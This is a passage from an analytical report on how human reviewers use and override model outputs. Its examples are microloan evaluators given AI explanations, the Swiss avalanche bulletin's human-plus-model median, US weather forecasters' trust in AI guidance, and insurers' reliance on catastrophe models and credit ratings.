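The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. But *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, reports that showing the reasons increased this gain only when evaluators had rich information, and reduced it when they had limited information. Lu and Zhang worked on both microloan experiments, so the agreement between the experiments is weaker support than a replication by another team would be.

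The algorithm was already accurate, and the gain came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected it. Showing the reasons changed which recommendations they rejected but did not substantially change how often they disagreed with it. The agreement rate alone would not have shown this improvement.

Evaluators chose best when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Suppose the algorithm recommends refusing the bakery's loan and lists falling revenue, a spotless repayment record and a sudden rise in cash as the main factors. Failing businesses don't usually show this combination, so an officer who notices it might ask about it and learn that the pipe burst and the insurer paid. Such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did.

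Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm simply because they made decisions differently, but this added no value, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. The useful overrides mainly corrected wrongful refusals, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. The experiment therefore supports teaching officers to look for inconsistencies in a file much more than it supports telling them to be sceptical in general.

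### Explanations that make an answer more convincing

An AI's reasons can also distract reviewers from what they know. In the experiment behind *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made their own decision first and then saw an AI's advice with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. In some rounds they also had information that the AI lacked. Seeing the reasoning led them to trust the AI more but use this information less. Recording a decision first evidently did not prevent the problem. The bakery's officer could read a careful argument about revenue and debt, find nothing wrong with it and forget that it leaves out the pipe.

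Wright (2026) reports a similar problem among 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, given without explanation, brought the evaluators closer to the verdict of four experts, but adding a language model's explanation removed that improvement. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators then let through fewer proposals that the experts disliked, but rejected many more that the experts would have advanced. The experts may also have been wrong, since nobody observed how the rejected ideas would have turned out.

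Greater transparency can also have the opposite effect. MIT Sloan describes a field study in which employees who allocated stock to shops were more willing to overrule an algorithm they could interpret than one they couldn't. But understanding the algorithm didn't always help them improve on it. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. The employees also knew that their peers had helped to develop and test the opaque algorithm, so opacity may explain only part of their trust in it.

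### Explanations that people avoid

An explanation has no effect on a reviewer who doesn't open it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that Chan recruited the 2,512 participants online. They judged pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10 percent and the other's at above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. Only some participants earned more if the loans were repaid.

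In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. But only about 45 percent chose to see the explanations, while about 80 percent chose to see the risk scores. Participants with a stake in repayment were more likely than the others to look at the risk scores and less likely to look at the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations. That gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so a general dislike of extra reading cannot account for it.

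Tying loan officers' pay to repayment gives them a reason to use the model well, but also a reason not to learn that a profitable recommendation is discriminatory. The people in the experiment were not bankers and faced no professional penalty for discriminating, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real lending department. A bank should still have someone whose bonus does not depend on the result check for discrimination.

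In Chan's second experiment, people also undervalued explanations when fairness was not at stake. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. Then they were told, for free, that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, they now knew the label was misleading. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose only when the experimenters guided them through the logic, and then by 23.7 percent.

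The bakery's officer faces the same problem. The burst pipe is a good reason to distrust the score if the score is high because revenue fell, but it matters much less if the score is high because the owner has been paying suppliers late for years. An officer who already knows about the pipe may feel well informed and skip the explanation of the score when it would be most useful.

### Fitting the screen to the reviewer

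The experiments disagree about explanations partly because reviewers had different information to check them against. A reason such as "revenue fell by a third" can help an officer spot an error if the officer also has the monthly accounts and can see that all of the fall came in three months. If the officer has only a dozen summary figures, the same reason just makes the refusal sound better founded. In both cases, the reason can accurately describe the model's calculation without being evidence that the result is right.

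For an officer who interviews borrowers, the bank should show the 9 percent estimate next to the 9.1 percent break-even point. Beneath it, the screen could name the factor that raised the estimate most, link to the record behind it and show what the estimate would be without that factor. If the bakery's estimated risk would be 4 percent with normal revenue, the officer can see why the pipe matters. These details should appear by default, because many people will not click for them. The officer's own interview notes should be just as prominent, because the officer may otherwise focus on the model's explanation and neglect them.

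A reviewer who has only the model's own data needs a simpler screen. The loan specialists did best with a message saying whether the score was above or below the right threshold. A long list of reasons would mostly give such a reviewer more chances to overrule a model that forecasts better than they do. If the bank has no legal or practical need for the reviewer's approval, it should also ask why they are reviewing the file.

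Whichever screen a bank chooses, it should test how the screen affects officers' decisions when the model is right as well as when it is wrong. Suppose explanations help officers catch 50 percent of the model's errors instead of 40, but also raise the share of correct recommendations that they override from 4 percent to 6. On 1,000 files with 80 errors, the officers would correct 8 more mistakes and introduce about 18 new ones. A test that used only wrong recommendations would show the improvement but miss the new mistakes.

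## Forecasting weather, floods and avalanches with automated guidance

Unlike a loan officer, a weather forecaster usually learns within days whether a forecast was right. Forecasters have worked from computer output, which they call guidance, for more than half a century. No other environmental field has such a long record of experts reviewing models whose errors are later discovered.

### The Swiss avalanche bulletin

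In winter, the WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research in Davos publishes an avalanche bulletin for Switzerland at 5 pm each day. It gives each region a danger level from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). Each level above 1 has three sub-levels, so a 3+ is near the top of level 3 and a 3− is near the bottom.

Ottmer's *Artificial intelligence and avalanche warning* describes how the forecasters worked in the early 2020s. In the morning the three on duty studied the weather outlook, observers' reports and feedback from mountain guides, and then each assessed the danger separately. At 3 pm they met to compare their assessments and agree on a joint one.

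Frank Techel, a forecaster and researcher at the institute, told Swissinfo that the growing volume of data had made it harder to combine everything into a consistent forecast. The institute now has a machine-learning model that helps with this. An older physical model, SNOWPACK, simulates the layers of snow on the ground at 142 weather stations in the Alps. The machine-learning model uses those layers and the weather to estimate the probability of each danger level, based on 20 years of past cases. It can't predict level 5, because its developers had so few examples that they merged them with level 4.

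The institute introduced the model slowly. In the first test winter, 2020–21, one team member monitored its predictions, but nobody used them for the bulletin. Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model*, found that the model matched the published danger level about 70 percent of the time. Most of its other predictions were one level below it. They did not analyse later winters, because all the forecasters could see the model's predictions from 2021–22 onwards and might have been influenced by them.

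From 2021–22, the forecasters consulted the model after their 3 pm briefing. When its prediction differed from their joint assessment, they re-examined the assessment and sometimes revised it. Techel found the model especially useful for drawing boundaries between regions with different danger levels.

Accounts of the next step differ slightly. Sciena's *AI* reports that the model was first used alongside the forecasters' own assessments in 2023–24, when they assigned danger levels. Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024), who built the service's new forecasting software, write in *SAFE* that the "virtual forecaster" was only a test version that winter and not yet part of the software. Both accounts can be true if the forecasters discussed the model's estimate but the software did not count it.

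By February 2025, the software also counted the model's proposal. Techel told Hartl (2025), in an interview for *World of Science*, that two forecasters and the model each proposed a danger level, and that the team started its discussion from the median of the three. A forecaster who disagreed with the median had to explain why to the others.

### Giving the model a vote

Taking the median limits the model's influence. If the two forecasters agree, their level is the median regardless of the model's output. If they disagree, the model can affect the starting point but can't move it outside the range of their two proposals. An average would give the model more influence. The software counts a 3− as 2.67 and a 3+ as 3.33, so if both forecasters proposed a 3 and the model's output was a 2, the average would be 2.67, or 3−, while the median would stay at 3. Winkler and colleagues described averaging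 in 2024, while Techel described the median a few months later.

The forecasters can also exclude the model when they think it is wrong, for example because rain has fallen as high up as the weather stations, and they can exclude a colleague who is still in training.

Winkler and colleagues justify combining the proposals as a way to reduce noise. The benefit depends on how far the errors overlap. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of

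√((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*)

times that of one forecaster. With unrelated errors (*r* = 0), two forecasters reduce the typical error to 71 percent of one forecaster's, and a third opinion reduces it to 58 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 87 and 82 percent, so the third opinion helps much less.

Techel told Sciena that the models make different mistakes from people, which makes them useful as a second opinion. But the errors can't be entirely unrelated, because the model learned from danger levels that people had assigned and uses many of the same measurements and weather forecasts as the forecasters. The forecasters also look at the institute's two other machine-learning models while preparing their own proposals, so those proposals, though separate from one another, are not fully independent of the machines.

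In the winter of 2023–24, the danger-level model was within one sub-level of the published bulletin in 88 percent of cases. Two forecasters are that close to each other 95 percent of the time. Winkler and colleagues consider 88 percent a good result. The figure measures how closely the model agrees with the forecasters' bulletin, so a model that copied their mistakes would score even higher.

Starting from the median could also anchor the discussion. Techel sees that as an advantage because it makes it harder for a forecaster with a strong personality to push a proposal through. Anchoring is a reasonable trade-off if the starting point is usually good, but it makes the separate proposals more important, since the team may not move far from their median.

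### When the forecasters and the model disagree

Techel treats a disagreement with the model as a sign that either he or the model has missed something. Sometimes he can tell which. For example, if observers have already reported large avalanches, he has a good reason to depart from the model, because it has no data on avalanches that have occurred.

He may also find an error earlier in the chain of models. In March 2021 the weather model underestimated a snowfall near Davos. Its daily forecasts for 14 to 16 March added up to 40 cm of new snow, while a three-day total based partly on measurements came to 59 cm. Using the lower forecasts, the danger-level model gave too little weight to level 4. A forecaster who looked only at the final danger level could not have noticed the error. Techel says he never relies on the snow-instability model's output without checking whether the simulated snow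 layers at a few stations look plausible.

Old weak layers buried in the snow are a harder case. They can stay dangerous for weeks after a storm, and the model tends to lower the danger level sooner than the forecasters do. In February 2021 its estimate for a station near Davos fell from 3 to 1.5 while the bulletin came down gradually from 3+. The model relies heavily on recent snowfall, so it may miss the weak layer. But the forecasters may also be too cautious, and Techel told Hartl that the team had not yet worked out how much weight to give the model here. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues note that comparing the model with the bulletin can't show which is right; that requires records of actual avalanches.

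### A test against 4,200 avalanches

In *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025) collected records of 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 triggered by people, from the three winters between 2022 and 2025. They used these to compare the public bulletin with three models, one for the danger level, one for the instability of the snow and one for the chance of a natural avalanche.

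Observers report avalanches, but nobody reports all the slopes where nothing happened. Techel and colleagues therefore chose 709 reference points in typical avalanche terrain and looked up what each forecast had given for them, day after day. For each forecast level they calculated:

event ratio = avalanches at that level ÷ reference points at that level

Suppose a forecast of "low" covered 10 avalanches and 10,000 reference points, and a forecast of "considerable" covered 200 avalanches and 2,000 reference points. The ratios of avalanches to reference points are 0.001 and 0.1. These ratios depend on how many reference points the researchers chose, so they are not probabilities of an avalanche. But the second is 100 times the first, and a forecast that separates safe conditions from dangerous ones should produce a steep rise like this.

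A forecaster could not improve this result just by issuing more warnings, because the researchers sorted each model's predictions into groups the same size as the bulletin's sub-levels. If the bulletin rated 36 percent of the reference cases as low, for instance, the lowest 36 percent of the model's predictions went into the bottom group.

For natural avalanches, the forecasters' event ratio typically rose by a factor of about 2.2 from one sub-level to the next. The factor was 2.07 for the natural-avalanche model, 2.0 for the danger-level model and 1.63 for the instability model. From the lowest group to the highest, the ratio rose more than 1,200-fold for the forecasters and 1,163-fold for the danger-level model. For human-triggered avalanches, the factors from one sub-level to the next were between 1.53 and 1.67 for the forecasters and just under 1.5 for the models.

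The forecasters therefore did slightly better, and Techel and colleagues report that most of the differences were statistically significant. But those tests compared 100 random resamplings of the data for each forecast, and drawing more resamplings would make even a trivial difference look significant. The size of the gap is more informative, and it was small against the best models.

The forecasters had more information than the models, so the gap doesn't measure human skill. They had seen the models' output before they published the bulletin, and they also had field observations and reports of recent avalanches, which the models lacked. A forecaster with no special judgement could have beaten the models by copying them on most days and raising the danger level whenever observers reported avalanches. Without the models' help, the forecasters might even have done worse than the models. Techel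 and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and take the close result as a sign of how mature the models have become.

Human-triggered avalanches are also a less reliable test, because the bulletin affects how many there are. At level 4 most skiers stay away and, as expected, the forecasters' event ratio dropped in the top group. A correct warning can therefore look like a false alarm. This affects the models less, because the public doesn't see their predictions.

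The service could learn more from its own routine by keeping each forecaster's proposal, the model's proposal, their median and the published level, and checking all four against later avalanches. It would then know whether the discussion improves on the median, and whether the forecasters are right when they exclude the model. It would be even better to keep proposals that forecasters made before looking at any model.

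Techel and colleagues conclude that public avalanche forecasting may be ready to move from mainly human to mainly machine-generated forecasts, but they add that Switzerland, with its dense station network, may be unusually well suited to this. Avalanche.report (2025) is more cautious in its slides introducing snow-cover models to users, recommending that they learn about the models but not yet rely on them fully for decisions.

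### What forecasters add to weather guidance

In 1977 Leonard Snellman, a scientist at the US National Weather Service, warned that forecasters were starting to pass on computer guidance without analysing the weather themselves. He called this "meteorological cancer" because he expected their skills to decline as the guidance improved. This was an experienced observer's judgement rather than a measurement, but it described automation complacency well before the term became common.

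Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, describe a newer form of the danger. High-resolution models now produce pictures of future storms that closely resemble real radar images. The pictures are often accurate, but their realism can lead a forecaster to treat them as fact. Stuart and colleagues suggest looking at an ensemble, a set of forecasts from several models or starting conditions. When those forecasts put the storm in different places, it is harder to mistake any one of them for an observation.

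Whether forecasters improve on guidance depends on which guidance they are compared with. In 2014, David Novak and colleagues examined two decades of forecasts from the US Weather Prediction Center. For rainfall of at least an inch on the following day, the forecasters' accuracy scores were 20 to 40 percent better than those of the two main American models and 5 to 15 percent better than those of the leading European model. For extreme rainfall of three inches or more, they improved on the guidance most at short range. They also greatly improved temperature forecasts when they changed the guidance by 8°F or more, which suggests that they made big changes only when they had good reason.

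But for maximum temperatures several days ahead, the forecasters did not beat the best ensemble guidance after statistical correction. This is a harder test than beating any single model, which a forecaster who looks at several models and knows their usual errors should be able to do. A formula can also combine the models and correct those errors. As in Switzerland, the forecasters had seen the guidance they were compared with. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much since.

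The pattern favours leaving routine forecasts to the guidance and keeping forecasters' time for severe weather. Stuart and colleagues expect forecasters' control over the forecast to shrink in this way as models improve. But forecasters who rarely make forecasts themselves may be out of practice when a severe storm arrives. A machine-learning model may also have few or no past extreme events to learn from, so its guidance may be less reliable just when an unpractised forecaster has to take over.

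### How US forecasters judge AI guidance

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters in 2021 and 2022. Each looked at one of two experimental AI products. One predicted large hail and the other predicted thunderstorm type. After reading a short description of the product, the forecasters rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters refused to give one because they knew too little.

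The forecasters then read more about the product, and data on its past accuracy raised the trust of 14 of the 16. This is encouraging, because accuracy is a good reason to trust a forecast. They still wanted to try the product themselves. One described needing to use a model a few times before believing in it, even if it had worked wherever its developers studied it. Forecasters learn from experience which models do well in which weather, and can then correct for a model's usual errors.

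Some of the forecasters' other reasons for trusting the product were weaker. Several trusted it because its output matched what they expected of a storm. Guidance is most useful when it shows a forecaster something unexpected, so a forecaster who trusts it for matching expectations may dismiss it when it would help most. Nine forecasters learned that the developers had trained the thunderstorm product on one weather model and then applied it to another. This is a cause for concern because the second model may have different errors. Learning this lowered the trust of two forecasters and made no difference to three, but it raised the trust of four, partly because the storms appeared in sensible places.

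For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) added 13 interviews about coastal fog to the same 16. They didn't tell 12 of the 29 forecasters that the product was AI until the end. None of the 12 thought less of it after learning this, and some said they would assume an AI product was better. The forecasters worried that AI would miss rare extremes, that colleagues would rely on it in conditions unlike its training data, and that it would replace them.

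Several also believed that an AI model keeps learning from its mistakes. Most weather models don't, because developers retrain them only occasionally. A forecaster with this belief might see the model miss a storm and assume it will do better next time. A weather service could correct the misunderstanding with a line of training material, which would take less effort than general warnings about over-reliance.

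These interviews recorded what forecasters think about AI, not whether they accept the right forecasts. Forecasters may still check a product carefully after rating it 8 out of 10, or follow it at the end of a long shift after rating it 3.

### The AI weather models of 2025 and 2026

The products in those interviews mostly reinterpreted the output of conventional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics. The newest AI models forecast global weather themselves, from patterns in past data, and need far less computing power than conventional models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally in February 2025, and the US weather agency NOAA followed in December. NOAA reported that its model improved forecasts of tropical storm tracks but was worse at forecasting intensity.

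That combination makes the reviewer's job harder, because a forecaster who sees the model place a hurricane correctly several times may come to trust its wind speeds too. The knowledge forecasters have gained from years of using physics-based models doesn't cover the new ones, and one forecaster Wirz interviewed feared that a model not constrained by physical laws could fail badly in unfamiliar conditions.

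The German weather service has given its forecasters time to learn about its global AI model. According to *AICON* (2026), they have compared the model's forecasts with those of the physics-based model ICON and other systems since September 2025. The developers consider this essential before full deployment because fire services, aviation and energy companies depend on the forecasts. The forecasters assess selected maps and weather events, so they could give too much weight to a few memorable failures. The service also scores the model statistically, which helps to guard against this.

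Running an AI weather model alongside a physics-based one gives forecasters a better check than running two similar models. But the AI models usually start from the same estimate of the current weather as the physics-based ones. If that estimate leaves out a developing storm over the ocean, both forecasts may miss it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### A 49-foot forecast at Grand Forks

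People who receive a forecast can also defer to it too much. In late February 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, if the rest of the season brought normal precipitation. The agency began to raise that figure only about a week before the river crested in April at just over 54 feet. The water overtopped the levees, and most of the city's roughly 50,000 residents had to leave their homes.

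In his 1999 study of the flood, *Who Decides?*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found that some people had taken 49 feet as the exact height to expect, and others as the most the river could reach. The city had survived a crest of 48.8 feet in 1979, which probably made the new figure seem manageable.

The flood forecast did not include a margin of error, although earlier forecasts had often been wrong by several feet. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 5 feet, a levee 3 feet higher than a 49-foot forecast has about a 27 percent chance of being too low. An official who knew this might have built higher, bought more insurance or planned an evacuation earlier, although there might not have been time to do all of it.

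The Grand Forks flood is weak evidence about automation bias among experts. Hydrologists produced the forecast using a computer model and a curve that converts the river's flow into its height. They had to extend the curve beyond the highest flow measured there, and the extended curve gave heights that were too low. Residents and officials were not reviewing the model's output and had no forecast of their own to compare with it. They trusted an official agency, which is normally sensible. The flood does show how a single-number forecast, whether from a person or a machine, can leave out the uncertainty that a decision depends on.

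Forecasters now often give a range, but its labels can still mislead. Before a snowstorm in December 2019, the Weather Service's office in Albany, New York, published low, likely and high snowfall figures. Stuart and colleagues report that the high figure in such forecasts is the 90th percentile and is titled "worst case scenario". If the forecasts are well calibrated, snowfall will exceed that figure in one storm in ten.

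## Insurance, ratings and climate-finance models

Insurers, investors and banks depend on models whose errors may take decades to show. A weather office can check within a few winters whether snowfall exceeds its high estimate in one storm in ten, but an insurer checking its 1-in-200 annual loss the same way would expect to wait 2,000 years for ten examples. Their reviewers therefore learn little from experience, and they take a personal risk if they depart from the figure everyone else uses. Many of these firms use the same few models, so an error in one would affect much of the market at the same time.

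### From a flood to a loss estimate

A catastrophe model combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard part gives each simulated event an annual probability and a strength at every location. The exposure part records each insured building's address, construction and value. The vulnerability part consists of damage functions, which convert an event's strength into the share of a building's value that it destroys. The model then applies the policy's terms, such as the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears).

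Suppose a policy covers a $10 million warehouse with a $500,000 deductible. Only three floods could reach the warehouse, and no two could happen in the same year.

| Flood depth | Annual chance | Share of value lost | Damage | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2% | 10% | $1.0m | $0.5m |
| 1.5 m | 0.8% | 35% | $3.5m | $3.0m |
| 3 m | 0.2% | 70% | $7.0m | $6.5m |

Multiplying each payment by its chance and adding the results gives an average annual loss of $47,000. The chance of paying $3 million or more in a year is 1 percent, so $3 million is the 1-in-100 loss. A real model does this for every building the insurer covers, because one flood can damage hundreds of them.

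The underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, can intervene at several points, including the input data. If the warehouse keeps its stock on high shelves, so that the shallow flood would do less than $500,000 of damage, the average annual loss falls to $37,000. If nobody records such details, a model may fill the gap with a local average. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper by the insurer Amlin and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warns that this can misstate the risk of a whole class of buildings without anyone noticing. The underwriter can also choose between a vendor's settings, such as hurricane rates from recent years or from the long-term record, or leave the model alone and add a percentage, called a loading, to its result.

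None of these adjustments helps much with a loss that the model leaves out. In 2011 the heaviest flooding in 50 years hit Thailand, which then had about a quarter of the world market for hard drives. Many of its industrial estates stood on former rice fields and flooded at the same time. Japanese manufacturers that relied on Thai factories then claimed for contingent business interruption, which covers a company when damage at a supplier stops its own work. *Blind Faith* (Leonard, 2015) explains that widely used catastrophe models did not account for these claims. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated its liability at £1.4 billion. An underwriter who had entered a manufacturer's premises in Japan into such a model would have seen zero loss from a Thai flood, and increasing that figure by a percentage would not have changed it.

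The floods clearly show a gap in the models but are weaker evidence of automation bias. To price the risk, an underwriter would have had to know which factories supplied each client and that those factories shared a floodplain. Nobody has shown that underwriters without models would have found this out.

### Underwriters on autopilot

Amlin and the Oxford Martin School use the term "autopilot" for a model taking over a calculation while the underwriter becomes its overseer. Older underwriters can draw on skills they learned before the models came into use, but younger ones may never acquire them. Automating a routine report can contribute to this change. A chief underwriting officer might once have received the company's risk figures every quarter, with an actuary's comments on their weaknesses. With automation, the officer can see the same figures every day, without the comments. The daily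 figures are good enough for monitoring, but the officer may start using them for strategic decisions too.

Slow feedback makes it hard to tell who predicts risk well. Anders Sandberg, a contributor to the Oxford Martin School white paper *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015), observes that a successful career in the field may be only luck. An underwriter who ignores a 1-in-100-year disaster has an 82 percent chance of getting through 20 years without one.

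Fear of blame adds to the problem, as it does for loan officers. According to MS Amlin's *Don't trust the autopilot*, underwriters see departing from the industry's standard view as a serious risk to themselves and their reputation. If an underwriter loses money by relying on the standard figure, many others will have done the same.

The white paper also covers familiar biases such as anchoring, but its most useful idea is biased error search, in which people look for mistakes only in results that surprise them. Suppose the true expected loss on every policy is 100, and a model estimates 80 half the time and 120 the other half, so its errors cancel out on average. An underwriter who expects low losses investigates every 120 and corrects it to 100, but never questions an 80. The average estimate falls from 100 to 90. Every correction was right, so the underwriter's override precision is 100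 percent, but the company now underestimates its expected losses by a tenth.

In 2012, a spreadsheet error at JPMorgan halved the volatility in a model of how much the bank could lose, lowering its estimate of risk. The bank was under pressure to bring that estimate down, and the error contributed to losses of billions of dollars. Automated data filtering can also hide a risk. Sandberg told Leonard that the German weather service gave too little warning of the storm Lothar in 1999 partly because its system discarded extreme sensor readings as implausible.

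These examples make the mechanism credible, but they don't show how often it affects underwriters. The white paper's main text relies on such examples, on psychology experiments with people who aren't underwriters, and on expert opinion. It presents the idea that underwriters who suffered losses from Hurricane Katrina are more wary of wind risk as a hypothesis.

### A score for dependence on models

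The white paper's working party, which included insurers, brokers, model vendors and a Bank of England actuary, designed a scorecard for companies to assess themselves. A company rates itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on ten factors. It multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides the sum by 5 to get a total between 0 and 100. The last two columns show a fictional catastrophe insurer's ratings in two successive years.

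| Factor | What the company measures | Weight | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Share of data from reliable, first-hand sources | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | Share of data less detailed than the model expects | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | How evenly results depend on different models | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | Share of models chosen on merit, not price or acceptance | 9 | 3 | 2 |
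| Model market | Share of models with fewer than three suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Autopilot | Share of key figures produced too often for review | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric error checking | Chance of a careful check on a normal-looking decision | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Control of the process | Share of modelling under documented controls | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | How evenly the company spreads its risks | 14 | 3 | 4 |
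| Market competition | Share of business in markets prone to deep underpricing | 14 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the ratings come from simple percentages. Model diversity uses normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided:

entropy = −(Σ *x*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ) / ln *n*

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the results that depends on model *i*, and *n* is the number of models. The entropy is 1 when the results depend equally on every model and 0 when they depend on only one. The fictional insurer uses three models, but one has five times the influence of each of the others. The shares are therefore 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, which give an entropy of 0.72 and a rating of 3.

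The insurer's total improves from 61.6 to 57.8. New suppliers entering the market lowered it by 4.4 points, and without them it would have got slightly worse. The improvement could therefore have happened without any change in the underwriters' behaviour. The autopilot factor has a similar weakness, because it measures how often the company produces figures and not whether anyone accepts wrong ones. To find that out, an insurer would need cases seeded with known errors.

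The weights came from expert opinion, a simulation and a pilot study of underwriters, because there are few records of past failures to fit them to. Amlin and the Oxford Martin School defend the simple sum by citing Dawes's work on improper linear models. That work supports adding up rough indicators when there is an outcome to predict, but nobody has yet compared these scores with later losses. The working party advises against using the scorecard for regulation or for comparing companies, since people would game it. It thinks the scorecard is mainly useful for getting a company to look at its own habits. That seems right. The rating for error checking, for instance, depends on how often someone carefully examines a decision that looks normal, which in the example is about one in a thousand.

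### One model or several

Suppose 20 insurers all use one hurricane model, which has a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong. The chance that all 20 are in trouble together is then also 10 percent. If five insurers use each of four models, with the same chance of error but unrelated errors, the chance that all 20 are in trouble falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least five are in trouble rises to 34 percent. On average, two insurers rely on a bad model in either case. Using several models makes smaller failures more common but a collapse of the whole market much less likely, and after a smaller failure the surviving insurers can keep paying claims and offering cover.

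Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer simulated how using several risk models would affect Europe's catastrophe insurers. According to INET Oxford, using four models instead of one halved the uninsured risks, let 20 percent more insurers survive and increased the capital available for new business by 50 percent. The simulation also reproduced the real industry's range of company sizes and its cycle of profits and losses, which is some reason to trust it. The size of the benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ. In Thailand, for example, four models would have been no better than one if they had all ignored suppliers. Vendors also fit their models to the same past disasters, which may make their errors similar. The white paper describes this problem in computing, where programmers who worked independently made similar mistakes in the same places.

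Bermuda is a centre for reinsurance (insurance for insurers). The Royal Gazette's *BMA flags limits of catastrophe models despite advances* (2026) summarises the local regulator's report on companies' 2024 filings. Two vendors dominate the market for catastrophe models. Many insurers license both vendors' models, but few use three models together. The regulator warned that if vendors' models underestimate losses, this may weaken the capital of the whole industry.

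The same filings show that Bermuda's insurers add a loading to the losses their models estimate. The loading averaged 11.9 percent at individual companies and 9.22 percent at group level, and loadings have been rising. These are useful margins for inflation in claims, but models can differ by much more. In 2007 Richard Trubshaw, a Lloyd's underwriter, told investors that his model put the loss from a Category 5 hurricane hitting Houston at $93 billion. A Lloyd's scenario gave $96 billion and a leading vendor's model only $42 billion. Adding 11.9 percent to the vendor's figure would bring it to $47 billion.

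Trubshaw also mocked the vendor for treating the event as a 1-in-500-year one when something like it had happened within the past century. This is weaker evidence than the gap in dollars, because a 1-in-500-year event has an 18 percent chance of occurring in any given century. He could see the gap only because he had his own model.

Regulation can make such independence harder. INET Oxford says that insurers under the EU's Solvency II rules can use only certified models, which leaves few suppliers. Leonard reports that models in Japan had to reflect the government's view of earthquake risk to be commercially viable, which ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake until one struck in 2011. Even a sceptical underwriter there may have had no practical alternative to an approved model.

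### When scores disagree

Banks and investors also buy physical-risk scores, which rate how exposed a building or company is to hazards such as floods, heat and wildfire. Many vendors sell these scores. *Let's Get Physical* (Hain, Kölbel and Leippold, 2022) compared metrics from six vendors and found that they diverged substantially, even when the methods were similar. The study compared scores for companies, which may own hundreds of sites, so its results don't show how far scores would differ for a single house.

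A disagreement between vendors that looks small can matter a great deal for a single property. If one vendor puts a house's annual chance of flooding at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage is 26 percent on the first estimate and 6 percent on the second. A lender who buys only one of the scores cannot see that the vendors disagree.

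A lender that can choose among several scores faces a different danger, because it may pick the lowest. Suppose four vendors' estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 30 percent. The lowest of the four will be about 31 percent too low on average. A lender should therefore choose its vendor, or its rule for combining vendors, before it sees the scores for a particular property. It can then treat a large disagreement between vendors as a reason to look up the building's elevation or flood history.

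### Credit ratings before 2008

The financial crisis had already shown how badly shared estimates can fail. A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower or bond is to repay. Before the crisis, agencies gave their top grade to many securities built from American mortgages, and investors across the market relied on the same assumptions about defaults. Amlin and the Oxford Martin School recount that those assumptions proved wrong for all the investors who relied on them.

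Some investors trusted ratings too much, but rules and contracts also required many investors to use them. A fund that could hold only highly rated bonds had to sell a bond that was downgraded below its limit, whatever its manager thought of the bond, and so did every other fund with the same rule. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, addressed both problems in October 2010 with its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* ("CRA" stands for credit rating agency). The board asked authorities to remove references to ratings from laws and regulations where suitable alternatives existed. It also asked banks and large investors to make their own credit assessments, which could draw on ratings but not follow them mechanically.

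### A climate damage estimate and its retraction

A bank that wants to know how warming might affect its loans needs a damage function, which converts changes in the climate into lost output across the whole economy. Many banks now use the one from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of 147 central banks and supervisors that publishes climate scenarios.

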